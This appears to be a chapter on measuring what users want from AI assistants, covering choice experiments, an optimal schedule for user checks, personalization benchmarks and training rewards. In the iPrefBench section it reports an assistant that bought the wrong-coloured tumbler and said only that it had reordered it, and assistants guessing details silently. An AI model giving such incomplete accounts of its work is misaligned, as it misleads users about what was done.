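Choices can provide information faster, because the tester decides which features vary and by how much. In a discrete choice experiment, or choice-based conjoint analysis, users repeatedly pick one of two or more options. The method assumes that each option has a hidden value (utility) for the user, who picks the option with the highest utility (*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, 2025). Marketing researchers have long used it. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) lists applications to smart homes, care robots and interfaces for generative AI, but many groups that study how people use computers do not yet use it as a standard method.

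Suppose the shopkeeper has to choose between these two options for having an assistant reorder his stock:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the order is right | 95% | 90% |
| Questions | 4 | 0 |
| Waiting time | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Price | €2 | €2 |

The usual analysis is a logit model. It gives each option a value *V*, which is the sum of its features multiplied by their coefficients, and turns the difference between the values into a probability:

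probability of choosing option 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(*V*₂ − *V*₁))

The probability is never 0 or 1, because people misread options, change their minds and care about things that are not in the table. Suppose the shopkeeper's coefficients are 0.10 for each percentage point of success, −0.25 for each question and −0.50 for each euro. Option 1 gains 0.50 from its higher chance of success and loses 1.00 from its questions. Its value is therefore 0.50 lower, and he will choose it about 38% of the time. In practice, the tester sees only the choices and looks for the coefficients that make those choices most probable.

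Dividing a coefficient by the price coefficient gives the willingness to pay. The shopkeeper would pay 0.25 / 0.50, or €0.50, to avoid a question, and €0.20 for each extra percentage point of success. These amounts are easier to compare between people than the coefficients are, because a user who answers carelessly will have smaller coefficients for everything, including price, and the division largely cancels this out.

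In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) had 1,999 American users of AI assistants make six choices each between two subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in price and three other features. On average, users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, almost four times the $2.97 they would pay to keep their conversations out of model training. They would pay $6.46 a month to avoid sponsored answers.

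### How many choices one person has to make

Zou's amounts come from one model for all users, with separate estimates for some groups. Six choices per person are too few to estimate individual weights. The estimate of the shopkeeper's dislike of questions is most precise when the two options in every pair differ by four questions and are about equally attractive overall. The standard error of the coefficient after *n* choices is then about 1 / (2√*n*). After six choices it is 0.20, nearly as large as the coefficient of 0.25. Reducing it to 0.10 takes 25 choices, or more if the pairs are less well designed.

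A common remedy is a hierarchical model, which treats each person's coefficient as a variation on the group's average and combines the two sources of information. How far it relies on the person depends on how precise their own answers are:

share of the estimate from the person's own answers = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the coefficient between people and *e* is the standard error of the person's own estimate. If *s* is 0.15, the share is about 35% after six choices and 69% after 25. With six choices, the estimate for someone with unusual preferences will be close to the group's average, although such users have the most to gain from having their own weights. A developer who can ask only a few questions might do better to assign users to a few types, such as "lawyer" and "shopkeeper", and check whether users of each type are happier with that type's settings.

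### Unstable answers and real money

A tester can check whether a user's answers are stable by repeating some of the pairs. Some answers will change even if the user's preferences don't. A user who chooses option 1 with a probability of 38% will give two different answers to the same pair 47% of the time (2 × 0.38 × 0.62). If the user has a 90% chance of choosing the better option, the two answers will differ only 18% of the time. Repeating pairs with a clear favourite is therefore more informative, and a user who often reverses those choices probably isn't reading the options or doesn't have settled preferences.

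Preferences can also differ from task to task. In Zou's experiment, users valued avoiding human review at $9.45 a month for tasks they did not consider sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a median willingness to pay of $8.99 a month for an assistant that helps with work, $3 for travel and $2 for emotional support. People who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something, but trust did not significantly predict how much they would pay. A tester who includes every answer of $0 in the average may therefore mistake distrust of the whole service for a low value of the feature being tested.

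People may not pay what they say they would. More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how assistants used their data, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. The concern may still have been sincere, since roughly 60% didn't know whether their assistant's provider trained models on their conversations. Zou treats the dollar amounts as relative values, not as prices people would actually pay.

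Two studies had participants bid real money for access to AI. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talked to four AI models and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then picked one model at random. Participants who had bid at least what the service cost to provide got access at that cost, and the others bought nothing. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid part of a fixed sum for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid $0.50 if they succeeded, and a random draw set the price.

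In both cases the bid determines whether the participant buys, but not the price. Bidding too low risks missing a good deal, and bidding too high risks paying more than the service is worth to them, so participants do best by bidding exactly what it is worth to them. A tester could estimate the value of fewer questions by having the same people try two versions of an assistant that differ only in how often they ask, then bid for each. But bids also depend on what people expect. A participant who won't pay $0.25 for a chance at $0.50 may dislike the tool or may doubt that it will succeed.

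### Limits that no payment can offset

All of these methods assume that enough of one benefit can make up for a drawback, which is false for some users and some features. Most of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed would never give an assistant access to sensitive data, even at a discount. If such a user rejects every option with data access, the logit model has no finite estimate for that coefficient, because a larger one always fits the answers better. If the tester pools answers across users, the refusals instead show up as a high average price, which is wrong both for the people who refuse and for those who don't care.

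Zou let participants choose neither plan but left those answers out of the estimate, so the amounts apply to people who would accept one of the two. It is safer to ask about absolute limits first, including irreversible actions that the user wants to approve, and to remove every option that violates them. The tester can then estimate weights from choices among the remaining options.

Adding up the features can also give the wrong result even when there is no absolute limit. Saving ten minutes is worth little if the order is wrong, so the value of speed depends on success. Walker and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in 1997 and suggested adding interaction terms (extra terms for combinations of features) to the formula. But each term needs its own weight, and estimating it takes even more data.

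### Interruption against rework

How often an assistant should check with its user is an important trade-off, and a developer can calculate much of the answer without asking users about their preferences. Checking after every step wastes the user's time, but if the assistant checks only at the end, an early mistake may spoil everything that follows. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) developed a model that finds the schedule of checks with the lowest expected time.

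They first watched eight people use three commercial assistants for tasks such as booking a trip and editing an image. Most of the participants dealt with mistakes in the same four stages:

1. Confirm: the user looks at the result and decides whether it is right.
2. Diagnose: if it is wrong, the user goes through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
3. Correct: the user tells the assistant how to fix it.
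4. Redo: the assistant repeats the work from that step onwards.

The model turns these stages into a formula. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. *T*(*i*, *j*) is the expected time from there to the end of the task, and *V*(*i*) is the lowest value of *T*(*i*, *j*) that any choice of *j* can achieve. With the same times for every step, the formula is

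*T*(*i*, *j*) = C + P(no mistake) · *V*(*j*) + Σ P(first mistake at step *m*) · [(*m* − *i*) · D + F + (*j* − *m* + 1) · R + *V*(*m* − 1)]

C is the time for a confirmation, D for inspecting one step, F for explaining the correction and R for redoing one step. The sum covers every step *m* between *i* + 1 and *j*. The first part of the formula is the confirmation. If there is no mistake, the task continues from step *j*. If the first mistake is at step *m*, the user inspects the steps up to *m* and explains the problem, and the assistant redoes steps *m* to *j*. The user then knows only that the work up to step *m* − 1 is right, so the rest of the task is planned from there. The formula leaves out the first run of each step because it takes the same time under every schedule.

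Dynamic programming solves a formula that refers to itself in this way (a recurrence) by starting the calculation at the end. The last check always comes after the final step, which gives the value for the last stretch. The program then moves back one step at a time. At each step, it uses the values it has already found to compare the possible next checks, and stores the best one.

### A five-step task

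Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with a task of five steps that succeed with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Multiplying these gives only a 32% chance that all five succeed. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The calculation omits the time spent explaining corrections, because someone eventually has to explain every mistake whatever the schedule.

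If the user has verified the first four steps, only a check after step 5 is possible. It takes one unit. In 15% of cases the step is wrong, which costs one unit for the inspection and one for the repeat, and then the user is back at the same point:

*V*(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + *V*(4))

This gives *V*(4) = 1.3 / 0.85, or 1.53. One step earlier there are two possibilities. Checking after step 4 and again after step 5 takes 3.06 units on average, while waiting until step 5 takes 2.39, so it is better to wait. Working back to the beginning in this way gives the full plan:

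| Steps verified so far | Best next check | Expected time to the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | After step 2 | 7.51 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| 1–2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 1–3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 1–4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |

If nothing goes wrong, the user checks twice, after steps 2 and 5. The early check is worthwhile because the first two steps are the least reliable, with a 51% chance that at least one of them is wrong. The row for one verified step applies only when the user has found a mistake in step 2 and the assistant has to start again from there.

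Under the same assumptions, checking only at the end takes 9.68 units and checking after every step takes 8.96. The best schedule takes 22% less than the first and 16% less than the second.

### The study with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. The 48 participants, from a university community, supervised a simulated assistant that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. The assistant made mistakes that real assistants had made. Each participant tried both schedules on all three tasks.

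With the model's schedule, participants took an average of 229 seconds per task instead of 265, a reduction of 13.54%. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 16% for the game and 7% for image editing. Of the participants, 39 (81%) said they preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. Most (77%) disagreed that the checks had disrupted their work.

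The benefit of intermediate checks depended on where the mistake was. They saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Some participants found a check at the end confusing because they didn't know where to start looking. Inspecting steps took up only 9% of the time, so measuring time alone would understate how much it bothered them.

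The 13.54% is probably too high for everyday use, because every run in the comparison contained a mistake. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of real runs would have no mistakes, and the extra checks would only add time to those runs. Participants saw six runs with a mistake and one without, which may also have made them favor checks more than they would with a reliable assistant.

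The schedule depends heavily on reliability. Under the model, a 16-step task should have a check after almost every step if each step succeeds 70% of the time or less, but only one check at the end if each succeeds 99% of the time. The assumed rates of 87.5% to 93% per step came from trials with earlier assistants. A developer should measure the current rate before adding checks, since checks that suited an earlier assistant may only annoy users of a newer one.

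The position of the checks seems to matter less than their number, at least when all steps are equally reliable. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the average time was only slightly longer with the best number of randomly placed checks than with their model's schedule. The study with people did not include random checks or checks after every step.

### Costs other than time

The model counts only time. A wrong flight booking may take two minutes to redo but cost €200, and a message sent to the wrong person can't be undone. Zhou and colleagues suggest also counting the money, emotional strain and risk involved in redoing a step, and adding compulsory checks for high-stakes actions. They leave personalisation for later work, so the seven participants who preferred a single check got the same schedule as everyone else.

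Individual trade-off weights could fill this gap. In the five-step task, suppose that being interrupted for a confirmation bothers the shopkeeper as much as five units of inspecting or waiting. Replacing C = 1 with C = 5 in the formula raises the total burden of the schedule with a check after step 2 to 19.8, compared with 19.0 for a single check at the end, so the single check is slightly better for him. The original schedule is still best for the lawyer, who doesn't mind being asked. The two can therefore need different schedules even when the assistant makes the same mistakes for both.

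Weights would also help with the model's questionable assumption that a minute of waiting is equal to a minute of attention. Running and rerunning the assistant's steps made up 78% of the time in the study. Participants had to sit through this, but someone at home could do something else in the meantime. If waiting counts for less, mistakes are less of a burden to repair, and the best schedule has fewer checks.

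The model also assumes that users notice every mistake when they check. In the first study, however, participants missed a mistake in five of 40 runs, though some of these cases had no clear answer, such as a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport connections. When Anthropic slipped a dangerous command into an approval request, most of its testers approved it. A check that the user just clicks through takes time and prevents nothing, so a developer should measure what share of mistakes users catch and include it in the calculation.

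A user with several assistants has to divide their attention among them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) recommends coordinating the assistants' questions centrally and weighing each one against the attention it uses. Assistants should also keep working after they ask, and withdraw a question if they find the answer themselves. Coordination helps mainly when the user is rarely available and searching for the answer takes a lot of resources, and makes little difference when the user replies at once.

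## Testing whether an assistant adapts to one user's preferences

The lawyer and the shopkeeper need different schedules of checks, but knowing this helps them only if the assistant then treats them differently. An ordinary test of task success can't show whether it does, because it compares every run with the same correct result. Testing adaptation requires tasks in which the correct result depends on the user.

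### An answer key for one user

The tester needs evidence about a user, a task that could reasonably end in several ways, and an answer key stating which result this user wants. The evidence can be a written profile or a record of past behaviour. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes explicit preferences, which users state, from implicit ones, which the assistant has to infer. A written profile mainly tests whether the assistant follows a preference, while a record of past behaviour also tests whether it can infer one.

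Suppose the consultant asks his assistant to book a hotel for a conference in Porto. The key could look like this:

| Detail | Where the answer is | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | In his history: he took the refundable rate on his last nine client trips | Refundable |
| Number of nights | Only he knows whether he will stay for the last day | Two |
| Location | He usually stays in the old town and walks, but his calendar shows a recent knee operation | Next to the conference centre |

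The assistant should infer the rate, ask about the nights and depart from his habit when choosing the location. The key must record where each answer comes from so that the tester can tell a needless question from a necessary one. It should also say how much a known preference counts in the task. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) uses three levels: the assistant should ignore the preference, let it support the answer or let it dominate the answer.

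*Dynamic Evaluation Framework for Personalized and Trustworthy Agents* (Shah, Joho and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test in which the assistant interviews a simulated user about one trip, then uses the answers to make recommendations for a second trip and for other kinds of booking. A dietary requirement mentioned during the restaurant search is probably relevant to the choice of hotel. But the paper also suggests that a taste for boutique hotels could lead the assistant to recommend a boutique car rental service, which seems much more doubtful. A tester should ask people who like boutique hotels whether they also prefer boutique car rental before adding that preference to the answer key.

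An assistant can score well without adapting to the user, by picking what most people like. To check for this, evaluators can repeat the tasks with no history and again with the history of someone who wants the opposite. If the assistant uses the history, it will score higher with the user's own history than in either of these runs. Evaluators can also run the tasks with the preference stated outright, to measure how often the assistant fails even when it has nothing to infer.

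### Inferring and asking in iPrefBench

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) bases its answer key on the difference between inferring a user's preferences and asking about them. Assistants operate a simulated iPhone that has 26 imitation apps and belongs to a fictional user called Jordan Avery. They receive a log of 3,051 past events, such as payments, messages and workouts, and can question a simulated user who answers only what they ask.

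Each of the 130 tasks leaves something out. If Jordan says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the log shows which restaurant that is, but only Jordan knows the time and the number of people. Where possible, the human reviewers set the details that only Jordan knows to values other than the app's defaults, so that an assistant would rarely succeed by accepting the defaults.

An LLM judge separately marks whether the assistant completed the required actions (such as making a reservation) and whether it got the details right for Jordan. A task has about two criteria for actions and three for details, and a run is a full success only if it meets them all.

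| Assistant | Actions completed | Details in the log | Details only Jordan knows | Full success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 47.7% | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 39.2% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 36.2% | 0.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 36.2% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 31.5% | 0.26 |
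| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 30.0% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 26.2% | 0.21 |

Assistants completed the required actions in 77.5% to 91.6% of runs, but fully succeeded in only 26.2% to 47.7%. Some of this gap is expected because full success requires meeting every criterion. An assistant that met each of five criteria 90% of the time, independently, would meet all five in 59% of runs. But most failures involved Jordan's preferences. Ning and colleagues found at least one wrong or overlooked preference detail in 89% of Claude Sonnet 5's failed runs and 84% of Qwen3.8-27B's.

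The assistants asked too few questions. On average, a task had 0.89 details that only Jordan could supply, but the assistants asked only 0.08 to 0.35 questions per task. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one question can cover several details. But 58.5% of the tasks needed at least one question, so even an assistant that combined all its questions for a task into one would have averaged 0.58 per task.

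Two further scores show how well the assistants chose their questions:

recall = (necessary details the assistant asked for) / (all details that only the user knows)

precision = (necessary details the assistant asked for) / (all its requests for information, including repeats)

Claude Opus 5 had a recall of 44.2% and a precision of 65.8%, which are consistent with it making 76 requests and obtaining 50 of 113 necessary details. Kimi K3's recall was only 15.9%, but it got 39.3% of the necessary details right. Although the two figures use slightly different averages, Kimi K3 must have guessed many of the details correctly. An evaluator who checked only the result would count these guesses as good service.

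Some details were wrong because the assistant didn't notice it had a decision to make. One assistant was asked for a round trip "for a few days coming up" and booked the dates that the app had already filled in. In other cases the assistant saw that something was missing and guessed. For example, it was asked to book a car for Jordan "with friends" and chose a car one seat too small for the group of five.

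A longer history didn't solve this problem. Qwen3.8-27B got 35% of the inferable details right without any history and 63% with the 50 most relevant events from the log, but the full log didn't improve on that. The model's recall fell from 33.6% without the log to 21.2% with all of it, perhaps because a long record of past choices makes a guess seem better supported than it is.

The benchmark has only one user, so it can't show whether an assistant would treat someone else differently. The reviewers also edited the log wherever the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed, so real histories are probably harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 5 played Jordan, judged the runs and was one of the models tested. This probably did little harm, because human annotators agreed with 97% of its verdicts on full success, and Gemini 3.7 Flash gave similar results as the judge.

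### The price of asking more

Ning and colleagues also had two of the assistants read the task and the log before starting, and ask about anything they could not work out. The last column below is calculated from recall and precision.

| Assistant | Instructions | Full success | Recall | Precision | Unnecessary requests in 130 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Ask when needed | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 19 |
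| Claude Sonnet 5 | Ask before starting | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% | 130 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Ask when needed | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Ask before starting | 35.4% | 69.0% | 60.9% | 50 |

Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded at 19 more tasks but made 111 more unnecessary requests, or about six for every additional success. Whether the extra successes justify the extra requests depends on the user. At the shopkeeper's rates of €0.50 for each question and €0.20 for each percentage point of success, the additional requests (about 1.4 per task, counting the necessary ones) would cost him €0.68, and the extra 14.6 percentage points of success would be worth €2.92. So even a user who hates interruptions could prefer the version that asks too much, if a failure costs him as much in these tasks as in the one he was asked about.

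The precision score also relies on the assumption that users don't want to be asked about anything the log already answers, so a request to confirm Jordan's usual restaurant counts as unnecessary. But a user may like to approve every booking, so a complete key would need to include the user's interaction settings as well as their taste in restaurants.

### When a habit is the wrong guide

In 34 of the tasks in *iPrefBench*, Jordan's usual choice is wrong or impossible. In some, the request contradicts the habit, as when Jordan normally takes the cheapest ride but wants a premium one for a special trip. In others, the habit has changed. For example, Jordan used to run in the mornings but had been cycling for the past month, and an assistant asked to record "my usual morning workout" started recording a run. In both kinds of task, the assistants completed about as many actions as usual but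 got fewer of Jordan's preferences right.

When the preferred option was unavailable, the assistants asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual, and all seven got right more of the details that only Jordan knew. Ning and colleagues conclude that assistants respond more readily to a visible obstacle than to uncertainty they have to notice. But each of these situations has only 10 to 13 tasks, so a single task can change an assistant's success rate by up to ten percentage points.

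Some runs went badly even when the obstacle was obvious. Jordan's cream-coloured tumbler was out of stock, and Jordan would have accepted a black one. The assistant bought a pink one and reported only that it had reordered the tumbler. Another assistant searched for an unavailable steak in ten different ways and ran out of steps with nothing in the cart. A third left Jordan's regular orange chicken out of a grocery order without asking about a substitute.

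A preference can also remain valid but not suit the situation. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 1,227 pairs of situations. The preference and the request are the same in both situations, but the preference should be applied in only one. When eight models wrote their own answers, they applied the preference in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0% of pairs and handled both correctly in only 3.6% to 18.3%. These figures exclude answers that offered an alternative for each situation without choosing one. Models did better when choosing from four prepared replies, and the best model handled both situations correctly in 66.4% of pairs.

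One pair involves a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee but has only enough credit for the self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and visiting another shop later. This counted as a failure, though a real coffee enthusiast might have agreed with the advice. A language model wrote the pairs. Two annotators reached 99.25% agreement about when the preferences applied in 200 of them, but they saw a revised sample, not the collection used to test the models.

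### Conditional preferences and past web sessions

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests more users over a longer period. It has 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences between them, and each user has a series of tasks such as ordering food or booking travel. New conversations and activity records arrive between tasks, and preferences appear, change or disappear. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 50.3% of its attempts, but it completed only 33.7% of tasks in all four attempts.

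Some of the preferences are conditional. One user drinks strong coffee in the morning but can tolerate only low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon, and asks for a coffee to stay alert in a meeting. The assistant has to remember this preference and find out when the meeting is. On tasks missing this kind of information, the Claude models averaged 27.4%, compared with 46.0% overall. This supports the finding in *iPrefBench* that assistants often fail to notice when they need to ask.

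Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptArena*, provide no one to ask. Their assistants have to infer preferences from past sessions on a shopping site, a discussion forum and a map service. A model generated the sessions by acting for ten invented users with 12 preferences each. The researchers then removed the statements of preference and wrote 480 new tasks. Two people who looked at 60 of the sessions identified the preference about 86% of the time, so most of the necessary evidence was there. The best result came from Gemini 3 Pro, and it shows why the comparison runs are useful:

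| What the assistant received | Task success |
|---|---|
| No information about the user | 7.71% |
| Sessions of a user with contradictory preferences | 7.50% |
| The user's own sessions | 15.62% |
| A list of all the user's preferences | 68.33% |
| Only what the task required from that list | 82.92% |

The improvement from 7.71% to 15.62% seems to come from adapting to the user, because it disappeared when the sessions came from the wrong user. But the low score doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro is bad at inferring preferences, because a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, inferred them from two sessions that a search program chose for each task. The search found the right session 71.88% of the time, but the assistants' behaviour matched the preference in only 22.5% to 29.8% of runs. A stronger model that read the sessions itself might do considerably better.

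Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22.92% of the tasks that depend on one preference and 8.33% of those that depend on two, which make up half of the tasks. Shin and colleagues interpret the drop as difficulty in combining preferences, but it is no larger than one would expect from having to handle two preferences instead of one. An assistant with a 22.92% chance of handling each preference correctly would handle two independent ones correctly only about 5% of the time.

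Stating the preferences helped much less in *VitaBench 2.0*, where it raised the Claude models' average from 46.0% to 51.2%. The assistants already had the full history in the standard runs, and they still had to apply several preferences at once while using many tools. In *PersonaCUABench*, too, showing the assistant the user's profile did not restore task completion. A developer whose assistant scores poorly should therefore try stating the preference before building a better memory, because the assistant may be failing to use information it already has.

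### Turning the scores into training targets

A developer who can score adaptation automatically can also train a model to improve the score. In November 2025, Sun and colleagues introduced PPP, named after productivity, proactivity and personalisation, and used it to train the coding and research model that learned 12 preferences about questions. The model makes several attempts at each task, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely in future. The reward is a sum of three parts:

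reward = productivity + proactivity + personalisation

- Productivity is the score for the task itself.
- Proactivity adds 0.05 if all the questions are easy for the user to answer. It subtracts 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require the user to investigate.
- Personalisation adds 0.05 if the assistant fully respects the user's preference about questions and subtracts a penalty if it does not. For example, the penalty is 1 if it asks anything of a user who wants no questions.

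Suppose an assistant gets a task score of 0.7 on one attempt, asks one easy question and respects the user's preference. Its reward is 0.7 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.80. On another attempt, it gets a task score of 0.9 and also respects the preference, but asks a question that the user has to search through code to answer. Its reward is 0.9 − 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.45, so training favours the first attempt even though the assistant solved less of the task.

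The researchers chose the reward's trade-off weights by experiment and applied the same weights to every user. In an early trial without penalties or bonuses, the model asked 4.65 questions, and only about half of them were good. With both, it asked 1.10, of which 93% were good. A user who enjoys discussing code might have preferred something in between.

On the coding task, the model respected the user's preference in 69.1% of sessions before training. Training with the full reward raised this to 89.3%, while training on productivity alone lowered it to 57.4%, even though the task score was just as good. A developer who trains only for task success can therefore make an assistant less adaptable without noticing it on the usual benchmark.

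PPP mostly teaches a model to follow a preference, which is easier than finding one in a user's history. Some of its test preferences are also artificial, such as wanting questions that have no commas or that include a joke. These preferences are easy to score, and testing on them shows that the training carries over to unfamiliar rules, but few users have them.

### What 33 people can show

In the study with 33 programmers, participants found the number of questions about right in 79% of sessions with the PPP model. The study planned 300 sessions, 100 for each of three models, so each person would have rated about nine. If the 100 sessions with the PPP model were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 70% to 86%. The true uncertainty is greater because the same people rated several sessions.

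The study is good evidence that real programmers can notice and accept behaviour that a model learned from simulated users. The PPP model asked questions in 98% of its sessions, compared with 35% for the other models, whose users often complained that they asked too few. The study is too small to rank models with similar ratings. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two averages of 100 sessions each has a standard error of 0.14. The PPP model's lead of 0.30 over the untrained version would then be just large enough to be statistically significant, while its deficit of 0.04 against GPT-5 would be too small to distinguish from chance.

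The 79% doesn't show that the model adapted to each person, because an assistant that asked everyone the same two questions might get a similar figure. To test adaptation, the researchers would need to recruit people who like questions and people who don't, and check whether each group was less satisfied with an assistant set up for the other group. The participants could also see the full problem description and the correct solution, which made questions easier to answer than they would be in a programmer's own work.

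### Accidental habits and changed preferences

All these scores depend on the accuracy of the answer key, and a key based on past behaviour can include preferences the user doesn't have. Suppose a traveller doesn't care where she sits and picks an aisle or window seat at random. The chance that her last five choices were all the same is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or one in 16. If the tester examines 20 such features of her bookings, the key will include just over one false preference on average, and an assistant that rightly ignores it will lose points.

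*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by requiring repeated evidence. It starts from more than a million social media events, many of which show only that someone scrolled past a post, perhaps because they were busy. An explicit action such as a like counts as one point towards a preference, and a weaker sign such as a long look counts as half a point. A lasting preference needs 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence, the equivalent of about 100 long looks. A short-term interest, such as one in the destination of a coming trip, needs only three points.

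Jiang and colleagues chose these thresholds for users with thousands of events a month. Someone who books two hotels a year would take a decade to make 20 choices, and the early ones would be out of date by then. For rare decisions, it makes more sense for the answer key to require the assistant to ask the user a question.

Some preference changes in *VitaBench 2.0* leave no direct trace in the user's history, such as when preferences connected with a pregnancy end. If the answer key reflects a change that the assistant has no way of knowing about, the test penalises the assistant for something a human assistant would also get wrong. Testers can find such cases by showing people the same history, as Shin and colleagues did, and can then remove or rewrite the tasks those people can't solve.

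### Keys written by models

Asking people what they want takes a long time, so many researchers have a language model write the answer key. *PowerLens* (2026), a study of phone battery settings, needed the preferred values of 18 settings in 720 situations. Collecting these from people would have taken 180 hours, at 15 minutes per situation. Instead, GPT-5.4 chose the values based on descriptions of invented users, such as a student and a commuter. An assistant that matches this key agrees with GPT-5.4 about what these users want, but real students and commuters may want something different.

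*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) warns that invented users and LLM judges may bias such benchmarks or make assistants look more capable than they are. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) provides some direct evidence for caution about the judges. It asked real users which parts of personalised research reports they liked, and had four LLM judges predict the answers from the same information. The test set contained two liked items for every disliked one, and the judges did no better than always predicting "liked". One compromise for a study like the one on battery settings is to have people answer 40 of the 720 situations, which takes ten hours, and report how often the model's answer key agrees with them.

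The risk is greatest when the model knows little about a user beyond age, sex or occupation. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that these characteristics predict the attitudes of simulated survey respondents much better than those of real people. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that demographic profiles raised the average accuracy of five of seven models, by up to 0.27, but only by making the answers for people in the same group more alike. It recommends that assistants collect a history of the individual instead of demographic labels. If one model writes the answer key and another is the assistant being tested, both may predict that a 70-year-old wants every step explained, and the assistant will get a high score for a guess that would annoy many 70-year-olds.

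*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) includes 72 model-written users, some of whom fit the stereotype of their occupation, some of whom defy it and some of whom are neutral. A tester can give an assistant equally clear evidence about each user's preferences and compare its scores across the groups. If the assistant gets 70% of details right for users who fit the stereotype but 40% for those who defy it, it is probably relying on the stereotype. Reporting only the average of 55% would hide this difference.

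## Choosing who gives the ratings

Ratings can come from a user with their own task, a participant recruited to do an assigned task, an outside annotator who reads the transcript afterwards, or a language model that plays the user. Using a language model would let a developer measure satisfaction without involving any people. These raters have different information, so they can't all report the same preferences.

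### Four kinds of rater

| Rater | What they have to go on | What they can report | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User with a real task | Their own goal, the conversation and, later, the consequences | Their own preferences, including which risks they accept | Little per rating, but few users respond |
| Recruited participant | An assigned goal and the conversation as it happens | How the questions, waiting and wording felt; losses only hypothetically | $5 to $7 per conversation |
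| Outside annotator | The transcript, and the logs if the tester adds them | Whether particular things happened; a guess at how the user felt | About £0.40 per transcript |
| Simulated user or LLM judge | Whatever text the tester supplies | The preferences in its instructions, as it interprets them | About $0.10 or less per conversation |

Only users can report their own preferences, such as whether a consultant would rather lose a prepayment than answer six questions. But most users never give a rating. According to *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), customers of an online donation platform rated 5.55% of 70,450 support conversations, and 70% of those ratings were the maximum of 5. Developers also have no users to rate a version they haven't released.

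Recruited participants are available earlier and experience the interaction directly, though they have less at stake. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) let participants choose their own maths problem or writing topic, because random assignment led to shallow conversations. The conversations averaged more than 20 minutes and cost $5.33 for maths and $6.50 for writing, compared with about $0.10 when a language model played the user. The overall saving is smaller if the assistant is expensive to run. In *PersonaCUABench*, playing the user and judging the result cost about $0.06 per run, but running the assistant cost $1.60.

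### What outside annotators agree on

Annotators are cheaper than participants, but a single annotator's rating of satisfaction is unreliable. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had 124 people read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. About five annotators rated each conversation on 18 qualities, imagining themselves as the person looking for a film. The researchers separated real differences between the conversations from differences in annotators' strictness and other noise. The reliability of the satisfaction ratings was 0.30 with one annotator and 0.69 for the average of about five. The formula for averaging the judges in *PrefIx* also applies here, so a tester who wants a reliability of 0.80 needs ten annotators. Ratings of how human the recommender seemed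 had a reliability of only 0.12 with one annotator, so reaching 0.80 would take about 30.

Asking annotators about many qualities added little information. Their ratings of satisfaction, trust and intention to use the service again rose and fell together, probably because they formed one general impression and answered every question from it. The conversations were between two people about films, so the figures may differ for an assistant that books hotels.

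More specific questions can help if the tester chooses them well. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people agreed more often about selected attributes of an answer than about which answer they preferred overall. Language models that read each item once agreed on 81.0% of judgements for a core set of 20 attributes, but on 76.5% across all 87, about the same as for overall preference (76.7%). An annotator can therefore probably answer "Did the assistant state the cancellation terms before paying?" more reliably than "Was the user satisfied?"

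If annotators do have to infer satisfaction, they need the option not to give a rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) has them look for clues in the programmer's next message to the assistant and choose "Cannot Judge" if they still can't tell after about three minutes of reading.

### How simulated users behave and rate

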